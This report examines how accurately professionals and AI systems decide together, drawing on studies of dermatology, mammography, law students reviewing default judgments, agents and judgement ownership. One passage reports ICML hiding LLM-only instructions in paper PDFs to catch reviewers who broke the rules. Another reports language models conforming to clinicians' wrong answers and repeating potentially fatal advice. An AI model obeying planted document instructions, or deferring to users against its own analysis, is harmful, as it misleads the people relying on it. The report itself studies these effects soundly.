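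Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their original choice. Nobody told them whether they or CORA had been right.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

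Chanda and colleagues described this behaviour with two rates. *Relative AI reliance*, how often a person who was wrong changes to the AI's correct answer, was 64.3 percent. *Relative self-reliance*, how often a person who was right keeps their answer when the AI is wrong, was 64.6 percent. Ideally both would be 100 percent. These physicians were clearly using some judgement, because someone who accepted every AI answer would score 100 percent on the first and zero on the second.

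Much of that judgement concerned the citations. In 23 decisions, the physician started with the right answer, CORA gave a wrong one, and the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer. The physicians kept their right answer in only 8 of these decisions (34.8 percent). When they thought no passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions (92 percent).

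It was reasonable to take CORA's citations seriously. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when at least two of them found a supporting passage, and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and citing it makes a wrong answer look as if someone has already verified it.

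The drop from 92 to 34.8 percent is large, but it is based on 48 decisions, and the true value of the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53 percent. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Some may have judged the sources more favorably because they already found the answer convincing, so the drop may overstate how much the citations influenced them. No comparison group reconsidered its decisions without help, so some of the overall gain may have come from taking a second look.

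### Joint accuracy from four kinds of case

Before the human and the AI combine their answers, there are four possibilities: both are right, only the human is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong. Joint accuracy depends on how often each occurs and what the human does in each case. The following calculation is original to this report and uses the counts that Chanda and colleagues published, along with others obtained from them by subtraction.

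| First answers | Decisions | Right at the end | Share right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 | 98.7% |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 | 64.6% |
| Only the AI right | 171 | 110 | 64.3% |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 736 | 608 | 82.6% |

The AI's own answer was right in the first and third rows, which total 644 decisions, or 87.5 percent. Physicians with the AI's help got 36 fewer answers right than the AI alone. They prevented 31 of its errors, but they rejected 61 of its correct answers and abandoned another 6 that they and the AI had agreed on.

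To match the AI, the professionals would have had to adopt 146 of its 171 useful corrections, or about 85 percent, instead of 110. Resisting its errors better would not have been enough, because keeping all 48 answers on which only they were right would have raised their total to just 625. Choosing the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it would have produced 692 right answers, or 94 percent, so there was unused room for synergy.

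The same reasoning works for any such pair. Let *b*, *h* and *m* be the shares of cases in which both are right, only the human is right and only the machine is right. Let *k* be the share of the first kind that stay right, *s* the relative self-reliance and *r* the relative AI reliance. If nobody finds the right answer when both start out wrong, then

joint accuracy = *bk* + *hs* + *mr*

The AI alone scores *b* + *m*, so the pair beats it only if *hs* is greater than *m*(1 - *r*) + *b*(1 - *k*). This means the human must prevent more AI errors than they introduce by rejecting the AI's correct answers.

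This helps explain why pairs did better when the human was the stronger partner. Suppose that *s* and *r* are both about 64 percent, as they were for the physicians, and that the human almost never abandons a correct answer that both gave. The pair then beats the AI only if there are at least 55 cases in which only the human is right for every 100 in which only the AI is right. The physicians had 28, while a human who is more accurate than the AI always has more than 100. The pattern would therefore appear even if strong performers were no better than others at knowing when to trust the AI, though they may well be better at it, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest.

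A better AI can also make the human's task harder. CORA correctly answered 86.4 percent of the questions eligible for the physicians' test when running on Llama-4 Scout, and 93.0 percent of a slightly larger set when running on GPT-5. As the AI's errors become rarer, a reviewer has fewer to catch, but each correct answer the reviewer rejects does as much harm as before.

All this applies to written questions, where the AI had all the information the physicians had. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and may know things nobody has typed in, so there should be more cases where only the doctor is right. A clinic would have to measure how many more.

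### Automation bias and its opposite

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, in settings such as aviation. People act on wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the system has failed to flag. The effort needed to correct errors contributes to this bias. In an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels, participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer.

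Experience partly protects professionals from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The researchers made up the suggestions and deliberately set a high error rate, so the experiment shows how much a wrong suggestion can influence a reader but not how often this happens in a clinic.

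*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people who distrust AI are less likely to accept its errors, using more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Dolan (2026) reports the details in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Each teacher saw a piece of student work, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a score of 5 out of 10, when the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers told some teachers that the score came from an AI system and others that it came from a colleague.

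When the score was too harsh, the teachers' final grades were 22 percent further from the correct grade if they believed an AI had given the score. This belief made no difference when the score was too generous, probably because teachers took severity for rigour, as they credited the harsh AI with high ability. These teachers had rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most said they did not want to use it. The effect of believing that a harsh score came from an AI was strongest among younger, better-educated teachers who were confident with technology. A reviewer's stated scepticism and technical confidence are therefore poor guides to how well they will catch errors.

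Professionals can also make the opposite mistake and discount good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, which is a mistake if both come largely from the same image, because agreement between them is then weaker evidence than it seems. Information about the patient's context did improve their performance.

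*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial consistent with this, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, yet physicians gained little from having access to it. That model is long out of date, but a more accurate model does not help physicians who ignore it.

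Auditors sometimes discount advice for reasons that have little to do with its quality. In one experiment, auditors received advice from a specialist who had relied heavily on AI (Illinois CPA Society, 2026). Those who had first thought about their weakest professional skills, often digital ones, gave the advice less weight and considered the specialist less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusions were the same in every condition. Auditors no longer discounted the advice after thinking about their strongest skills. According to Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, auditors discounted the advice to defend against a threat to their sense of their own AI skills. If so, warning auditors that AI is about to make their expertise obsolete could make them worse at using AI.

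The 46 physicians sometimes deferred to CORA when it was wrong, but more often discounted it when it was right. They gave up 17 right answers for CORA's wrong ones and rejected 61 of CORA's right answers. Resisting CORA's answers that had no supporting citation also lost more right answers than it saved. In 75 of these cases, either the physician or CORA was right, and CORA was right in 50. The physicians kept 23 of their own 25 right answers (92 percent) but rejected 33 of CORA's 50.

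Telling professionals to be more sceptical can therefore make joint decisions less accurate, because scepticism tends to raise self-reliance but lower AI reliance. On the physicians' questions, it took a gain of about three and a half points in self-reliance to offset a one-point fall in AI reliance. A clinic might still prefer sceptical professionals if the errors that AI introduces do more harm than the errors it could have prevented, but accuracy doesn't measure that harm.

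### Law students and default judgments

Some human–AI pairs at least match the AI alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can grant the creditor a default judgment when the person sued does not respond, but staff should first check that the paperwork meets more than a dozen legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have refused judgment outright in 4 percent, reduced the amount in 10 percent and required corrections in 32 percent.

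The researchers built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1 that recommends a decision on each requirement and quotes the relevant lines from the case file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster than students without it.

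The table gives the percentage of correct decisions in 204 reviews per group. The last column, another calculation made for this report, shows the score someone would get by approving every case without reading it.

| Requirement | Defective cases | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 78 | 87 | 88 | 84 |
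| Debtor's address | 19 | 85 | 89 | 92 | 91 |
| Amount matches the complaint | 18 | 90 | 93 | 91 | 91 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 88 | 92 | 93 | 97 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |

Students using the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues could not rule out chance. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though some accepted wrong recommendations.

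The task probably helped. If the assistant reports that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 and quotes the sentence, a student can check the quotation in seconds, whereas finding the date without help means searching about 55 pages. The physicians' passages were harder to use for checking an answer, because a paragraph on the right disease may not show which treatment is best. A citation is most useful when it proves the answer and takes less work to check than the answer takes to find.

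The last column of the table shows that accuracy can mislead when few cases are defective. On the chain of ownership, someone who reads nothing would score higher than a careful reviewer with AI. The share of defective cases that the reviewer catches matters most to a person facing an unjustified judgment. Students alone caught 61 percent of the requests for more money than the complaint allowed, and students with the assistant caught 94 percent, although their overall accuracy on that requirement hardly changed. On the chain of ownership, both groups caught half of the six defects. These shares rest on very few cases, so they are more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measure of the assistant's effect.

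The students were also new to the work and had more than twice as much time as court staff have. The experiment doesn't show whether, under a four-minute limit, they would check fewer quotations and accept more wrong recommendations, or whether the assistant would help them even more.

Combining a professional's judgment with an AI's does not necessarily improve accuracy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a forecasting tournament about business ventures in which the combined predictions of the best human expert and the best model were no more accurate than the model's alone. The human and the model never saw each other's reasoning, so neither could catch the other's mistakes.

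### The professional's check as a component

Medical device regulators have asked for evidence on joint performance for some years. In October 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued ten principles for devices that use machine learning. In MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), the seventh principle focuses on the human–AI team "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation".

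The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) adopted an expanded version of the earlier principles in January 2025, according to the FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) adds that developers should assess the human–AI team in the setting where people will use the device, and consider users' skills, understanding of the output and potential for overreliance. Testing a sepsis alert on stored records would not satisfy this principle, because it leaves out how nurses respond to the alert.

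IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) lists automation bias, dismissal of good advice and "verification fatigue", in which constant checking wears people down, as risks. It recommends that manufacturers of devices that support clinical decisions consider studies that explicitly assess the performance and safety of the human–AI team. It also warns that these risks may develop over time and go unnoticed in testing or early use.

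None of this binds anyone directly, because the forum issues principles and its draft is explicitly neither regulation nor guidance. The draft is also written for manufacturers, who can test a device with typical users but not with the staff of every hospital that buys it. If a hospital gives its doctors half the time that the manufacturer's test readers had, the test results may not apply there.

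If the team is what counts, the professional's check is one of its components and has an error rate like any other. The physicians' results can be read this way. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of these, about a third. It was right in 644, and they ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of these, about a tenth. Because CORA was right so much more often than it was wrong, the check added more errors than it removed, leaving 128 wrong answers instead of the 92 there would have been without it.

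This finding rules out a common assumption in AI policies, that a professional's review makes the output safe. It doesn't justify taking physicians out of clinics, where they do much more than answer multiple-choice questions. A hospital or law firm that relies on such a review needs to know at least what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch and what share of its correct outputs they make wrong. Trials that compare whole workflows, as MASAI did, measure the team's result without separating out these two rates. The rates can also change as the AI improves, workloads grow or reviewers lose skill.

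After more than 1,500 cases involving material made up by AI, courts and professional bodies have told lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, objects that nobody can judge how much to rely on a tool without knowing how often it fails at legal work, how badly, and how easily a reviewer can detect the failure. There is very little research on any of these. Williams adds that the burden is heaviest for those with the fewest resources, such as legal aid programmes that are supposed to track their own error rates.

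Individual professionals, like the ward doctor with her ten sepsis alerts a month, see too few cases to fill this gap themselves. Between them, the 46 physicians answered 48 questions on which they were right and the AI was wrong, about one each. They kept their correct answers 64.6 percent of the time, and even this pooled estimate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

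## Deciding what the AI may do and who gives an opinion first

A professional's ability to catch an AI's errors depends partly on which cases she sees and when she sees the AI's opinion. A radiologist who sees the AI's mark before she looks at the image has a different task from one who sees it afterwards, and neither can catch errors on images that never reach her. Somebody makes these choices before the first patient arrives, sometimes just by accepting the software's default settings. The division of work is therefore the first thing to govern. It may also affect accuracy, since experiments that divided the task between human and AI tended to report more synergy.

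INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* describes four divisions of work, drawing on a study of clinicians who use AI for imaging in Danish hospitals. Under *parallel expertise*, the clinician and the AI each interpret the scan and produce separate results. Under *augmented expertise*, the clinician decides, using the AI's marks or probabilities to see where to look more closely. Under *collective expertise*, each contributes something the other can't, such as a statistical pattern from the AI and the patient's history from the clinician. Under *forwarded expertise*, the AI's output is the working decision, and the clinician passes it on or carries it out. Clinicians are most exposed to blame for decisions they did not shape under this last model, and the article recommends matching responsibility to actual decision-making power. It gives no accuracy figures,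 so the four models are more useful for describing how work is divided than for ranking the options.

The Danish clinicians often changed the order of their work to make their own assessment before consulting the AI, because they wanted to keep a sense of being in charge. Researchers have started to test whether this order also leads to better decisions.

### The AI as second reader

In breast screening, AI can replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. The software and the remaining radiologist read it separately, and people settle any disagreements. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that 30 British screening sites are testing this replacement. The trial began in England in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*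 (2026).

An earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, gives some idea of what to expect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2 percent fewer. Both results met the trial's test of non-inferiority, meaning neither was worse than standard reading by more than a margin fixed beforehand.

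Replacing a reader with AI saves less time than it seems to, because every woman recalled for further tests also takes up a radiologist's time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if recalls rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent of women, the extra work would exceed the saving from replacing one reader. The studies it reviews found little or no increase in recalls, so the estimate shouldn't be read as a forecast, but it does show that the margin is narrow.

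### Before or after the doctor

A doctor can consult the AI before or after forming her own diagnosis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and gave them an hour to work through up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case itself, compare its analysis with the physician's, and criticise both.

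Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and kept or revised what they had written. Physicians who did not know where each answer came from graded it on a 19-point scale covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

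| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for asking the AI second to an 8-point advantage for asking it first, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, though the true difference could be as small as 1 point. Neither group did better than the AI alone.

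No randomised group worked without AI throughout. The 43 physicians scored 75 percent on their own first answers, so some of their later improvement may have come from reconsidering the cases. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent. The written cases also included facts that a doctor in a clinic would have to find out.

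Ordinary GPT-4 had hardly helped physicians with the same set of cases in the 2024 trial, and Everett and colleagues credit their structured procedure for the difference. That is plausible, but 32 percent of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent of theirs, so experience with AI may explain part of the difference.

Asking the AI second made it more likely to repeat the physician's own diagnoses, a drawback that the physicians could not see. Everett and colleagues later examined a sample of 58 cases. When the AI answered first, its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3 percent of cases. When it had already received the physician's answers, its list contained all three in 48 percent of cases, despite instructions to disregard them.

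### Why the second opinion may not be a second opinion

Some of the same researchers then measured how much a doctor's reasoning changes an AI's answer. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 21 configurations of eight language models. They gave each model the facts of the case alone, then the same facts with a simulated clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and told it both times to do its own analysis.

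Expert reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to list the correct diagnosis. Some of this gain was probably copying, since the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. Misleading reasoning, which omitted the correct diagnosis, made them 5.4 points less likely to list it. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the spread between models is more informative than any one figure.

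The models also repeated bad advice. The misleading clinician proposed some next steps that expert raters judged potentially fatal, and the average model repeated 32 percent of these at least once in 20 runs. Keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5 percent but also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones.

A model that simply resists clinicians' arguments isn't a solution, because clinicians are often right. GPT-4o always switched to the correct diagnosis when a clinician argued for it, but it also dropped a correct diagnosis 97 percent of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning on switched in response to only about 6 percent of the arguments for a wrong diagnosis, but also to only about 27 percent of the arguments for the correct one.

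A doctor loses an independent check on her errors when the AI has seen her answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that she is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases. An AI that sees only the facts is wrong in 15 percent of cases, whether or not she is right, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer. The AI disagrees with her in 170 of the 200 cases she gets wrong. The two agree in 710 cases, and their shared answer is right in 96 percent of them.

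If the AI instead sees the doctor's answer first, and adopts it in 40 percent of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, it contradicts only 102 of her errors. When the two agree, they are right only 88 percent of the time. The AI's own accuracy falls only from 85 to 83 percent, so a hospital that tested only accuracy would miss the problem, and the doctor would feel reassured by agreement that she had partly produced.

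If a model tends to conform to the clinician's opinion, Lopez and colleagues advise getting the model's opinion before entering one's own. In their tests of three models, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident also recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. But a hospital can keep each opinion from influencing the other. The software can analyse the facts before the doctor types anything and hide the result until she has recorded her own answer, much as the radiologists in MASAI kept the AI's marks hidden until they had finished reading. The doctor can then compare her reasons with the AI's.

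Separate answers do not guarantee independent errors. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had language models write separate opinions as different medical specialists and then combine them in a joint report. The joint reports scored higher than the primary specialist's opinion on all five criteria used for both. But in each test a single model played every role, so its specialists could all miss the same things. An AI and a doctor can also make the same mistake if both rely on the same incomplete case notes.

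### Sorting cases by risk

The arrangements described so far treat every case the same way. An AI can also sort cases so that professionals spend more time on the risky ones. In the MASAI mammography trial, for example, only examinations with the top score had a second reader.

The AI-supported programme recalled 1,110 women, compared with 1,027 without AI support, with no clear increase in false alarms. Of the 76 additional cancers that Hernström and colleagues found in the AI group, 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some such cancers would never have caused harm.

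A programme that gives most images one reader instead of two might miss cancers that appear later. The main test is the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening did not find and which doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out the 20 percent increase that the trial set as its limit. The sorting therefore saved 44 percent of readings without a material rise in interval cancers. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would have done no harm.

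*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection also rose with AI in routine screening, from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany. The Swedish figures are stronger evidence because assignment was random.

Two details of MASAI are worth copying. The researchers analysed safety in the first 80,033 women before reporting on the whole trial. They also sent the 342 examinations that the software failed to analyse to standard reading, which a service may be unable to do if it has already dismissed its second readers.

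A software update can also change which women get two readers instead of one, without anyone deciding to make that change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. Under MASAI's rule, installing the newer version would send more cancers to two readers, but another update might send fewer.

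### Letting the AI decide routine cases alone

At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram in MASAI, but some services let the AI decide without a professional. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its readings at the point of care. The software detected 87.2 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it.

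A simple rule helps to decide when this is acceptable: let the AI decide a class of cases alone when the expected harm from the extra errors is less than the value of the reviewing time saved. Let *a* be the AI's error rate in that class, *r* the error rate when a professional reviews its decisions, *H* the average harm from an error, and *T* the value of the time that one review takes, in the same units as the harm. Delegation is then worthwhile if

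(*a* - *r*) × *H* < *T*

A hypothetical service handles 10,000 cases. Of these, 7,000 are routine, with an error rate of 0.5 percent for the AI alone and 0.4 percent after review. The other 3,000 are hard, with an error rate of 5 percent after review.

| | Review every case | Review only hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 7,000 routine cases | 28 | 35 |
| Errors in 3,000 hard cases | 150 | 150 |
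| Total errors | 178 | 185 |
| Reviews | 10,000 | 3,000 |

The 7,000 reviews of routine cases prevent seven errors, or one per 1,000 reviews. At three minutes per review, preventing one error takes 50 hours of professional time. That is far too much time to spend avoiding a repeat blood test, but it may be well worth spending to avoid a missed cancer.

The effect of delegation also depends on how the saved time is used. The 7,000 reviews take 350 hours, which would give professionals seven more minutes for each hard case. If those minutes prevented more than seven of the 150 errors in hard cases, delegation would reduce total errors. If managers cut staff instead, the service would save money, but patients would be exposed to the seven extra errors.

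Reviewing sometimes increases errors. On the dermatology questions that 46 physicians answered with CORA, reviewed answers were wrong more often than the AI's own. In such cases *a* is smaller than *r*, so the rule favours delegation even if reviewing costs nothing.

### What the arithmetic leaves to judgement

The rule needs an estimate of harm, and reasonable estimates can differ widely. Two economic models of breast screening illustrate this. Both measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* includes a scenario in which one radiologist reads every mammogram with AI, and another in which nobody reads those with low scores. The second scenario saves a further €20,937 in screening costs but cuts the health gain from 8.8 to 5.2 QALYs, a saving of about €5,800 for each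 QALY lost.

*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* models the British programme. Going from one radiologist plus AI to AI alone saves a further £129 per woman and loses 0.0001 QALYs, or about £1.3 million saved per QALY lost. At the British model's value of £20,000 per QALY, removing the radiologist is clearly worthwhile in Britain but clearly a mistake in Sweden. The Swedish figure, unlike the British one, leaves out the cost of cancer treatment, but this seems unlikely to explain a difference of more than two hundredfold. Anyone who bases a delegation decision on one such model should find out how it estimates the cancers that the AI would miss.

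The total also doesn't show who bears the seven extra errors. Suppose they all fall on a group that makes up a tenth of the routine cases, perhaps because the AI's training data included few people like them. Their error rate would rise from 0.4 to 1.4 percent, while everyone else's stayed the same. Many people would reject that even if they accepted seven errors spread evenly. Patients may also object to delegation itself. According to *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, survey respondents preferred AI-assisted to fully autonomous screening and expected healthcare providers to remain accountable.

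The error rates may not hold locally either. If the AI's true error rate on a hospital's routine cases were 1 percent instead of 0.5, delegation would add 42 errors instead of seven. A trial run of 500 routine cases would produce about five errors at the higher rate and two or three at the lower one, too few to tell the two rates apart. The service needs a much larger test before it delegates, and regular checks afterwards that the rates have not changed. The test must also count hard cases that the AI wrongly sorts as routine, because no professional will see them.

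Finally, someone has to control the boundary between cases the AI handles alone and cases a radiologist sees. A supplier can move it with an update, and a manager trying to shorten a waiting list has a reason to call more cases routine. Under the stewardship model, a named group that includes practising professionals would approve any change after seeing the error rates on both sides of the new boundary. If managers alone controlled it, radiologists would be responsible for misses on images that managers had decided they should not see.

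### An agent under supervision

With an agent, the professional makes the same choice for each step of a task. An accountant might let an agent match payments to invoices by itself, because a wrong match is easy to reverse, but insist on approving any transfer of money. Errors also build up. If an agent gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time and errors are independent, about one 20-step task in ten will contain an error. An error rate that is tolerable for a single routine decision may therefore be too high for an agent, unless the professional checks its work before any step that is hard to undo.

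One way to supervise an agent is to have it state in advance what would make it change course. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical agent that writes plans with such conditions. For a 68-year-old on continuous oxygen whose cancer seemed to have returned, the agent ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, made more intensive treatment depend on further tests, and named palliative radiotherapy or supportive care as the fallback. A physician can question or change these conditions before acting on the plan.

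The researchers asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans and scored the plans from 0 to 100 on how fully they met requirements based on a specialist panel's work. The plans averaged 53 points without help, 61 with reference material from the agent's knowledge base, and 66 with the agent. The agent's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it assisted. Part of that gap may come from physicians leaving out what they consider obvious, since the score counts only what is written.

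This test covered plans that nobody carried out, so it does not show how often a supervising physician would notice that an agent had continued when one of its stopping conditions applied.

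## Keeping professional judgement: independent opinions, sign-off and skill

A physician who approves an AI agent's treatment plan signs it, so everyone knows whom to ask about it, but she may still be unable to say why the plan puts radiotherapy first. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls this an *unowned judgement*, meaning an evaluation, claim or decision that AI has shaped and that no person or institution is ready to defend. The opposite is *judgement ownership*, in which a named person understands a judgement, endorses it and answers for its consequences.

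### What the question "was AI used?" leaves out

Many institutions respond to AI-assisted work by asking people whether they used AI. Ye compares two peer reviewers. One forms her own view of a paper and has an AI tidy her sentences, while the other submits objections that a model wrote and that he could not defend. Both have to answer yes. The question can also fail to reveal reliance on AI, since a person can write every sentence of a document but build it around a chatbot's idea. Even honest people may not know what to disclose. Ye cites work by Kim and colleagues suggesting that AI has limited influence on a project's overall direction but more on its small decisions, which users do not always recognise.

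In 2026, ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, had two policies on reviewers' use of LLMs. Policy A banned them. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the paper's authors or write the review itself. The conference suggested that reviewers under Policy B read the paper with the LLM's help, write down the paper's strengths, weaknesses and an overall verdict without the LLM, then use it again to polish the review.

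To find people who broke Policy A, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that only an LLM would read. It told the LLM to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random for that paper from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. The organisers put the probability of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

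They were entitled to enforce an agreement, but they make no claim about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The trick mostly catches people who paste in the PDF and copy out the result. Ye points out that it doesn't show which parts of a review someone delegated or whether they could defend them. It is even less useful under Policy B, because the hidden phrases could also appear in a review that someone wrote herself and then had an LLM polish. This method therefore can't enforce the ban on delegating judgement, which is the rule that matters most for ownership.

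ICLR, another machine learning conference, requires authors and reviewers to disclose any use of LLMs and holds them responsible for the output. Such a rule depends on people being honest about their AI use, which can harm their reputation. Ye describes research in Chinese newsrooms from *Can GenAI Move from Individual Use to Collaborative Work?* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Journalists there widely used AI to draft, summarise, translate and edit, but they often kept quiet about it because colleagues might think them lazy or careless. In what Ye calls a "dark forest of effort", they see only each other's finished work, so they can't discuss which uses are fine and which hand over editorial judgement.

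The journalists' fear seems reasonable, at least if doctors are any guide. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* reports an experiment in which 276 clinicians read about a physician and rated the physician's skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 for a physician who used no generative AI, 4.99 for one who used it only to verify decisions, and 3.79 for one who used it as the main tool for decisions. The lowest rating may be fair, since that physician might not own the decisions, but the physician who used AI only as an extra check was also rated almost a point lower than the one who used none. Patients may react similarly, though less strongly. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found that 1,276 US adults rated physicians as slightly less competent, trustworthy and empathic if they used AI, even for administration.

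Ye argues that people should disclose what the AI did, since editing a sentence is very different from recommending a decision, and that they should not automatically lose credit for doing so. More detailed logging is probably a poor substitute, because managers can read a log as proof that someone did less "real" work, and staff who expect this will move to private tools that keep no log.

### Ownership checkpoints

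Ye's main proposal is to choose a few decisions for which someone must explicitly take ownership. At such a *judgement ownership checkpoint*, a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correction, but nobody needs to keep every prompt. In peer review, this would apply to a paper's novelty, its weaknesses and the final recommendation, and in journalism to the framing of facts, the interpretation of sources and the risks of publishing.

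Ye gives examples of these decisions but no general rule for choosing them. A distinction in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* can serve as one. Work is *information-intensive* if someone can check the result by tracing it to a source or recalculating it, such as taking the date and amount from a signed loan agreement. It is *evaluative* if accepting the result means choosing between defensible assumptions or deciding how far to believe a source, such as judging whether a manager's email is credible evidence that a company will soon refinance its debts. Checkpoints belong on evaluative decisions that affect what happens to a client or patient. The line is not always clear. Two people with accounting backgrounds agreed on how to sort 18 of 20 invented cases, but there were only 12 that both treated as a single task of one type.

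A hospital discharge shows which steps need a checkpoint. Suppose an 81-year-old woman who lives alone on the second floor has spent six days in hospital with pneumonia. An AI system drafts her discharge letter, lists her medicines and rates her risk of readmission as low. Copying her blood results into the letter needs no checkpoint, because anyone can compare them with the record. Three decisions need one: whether she is well enough to leave, whether she can manage at home, and which medicines she should take.

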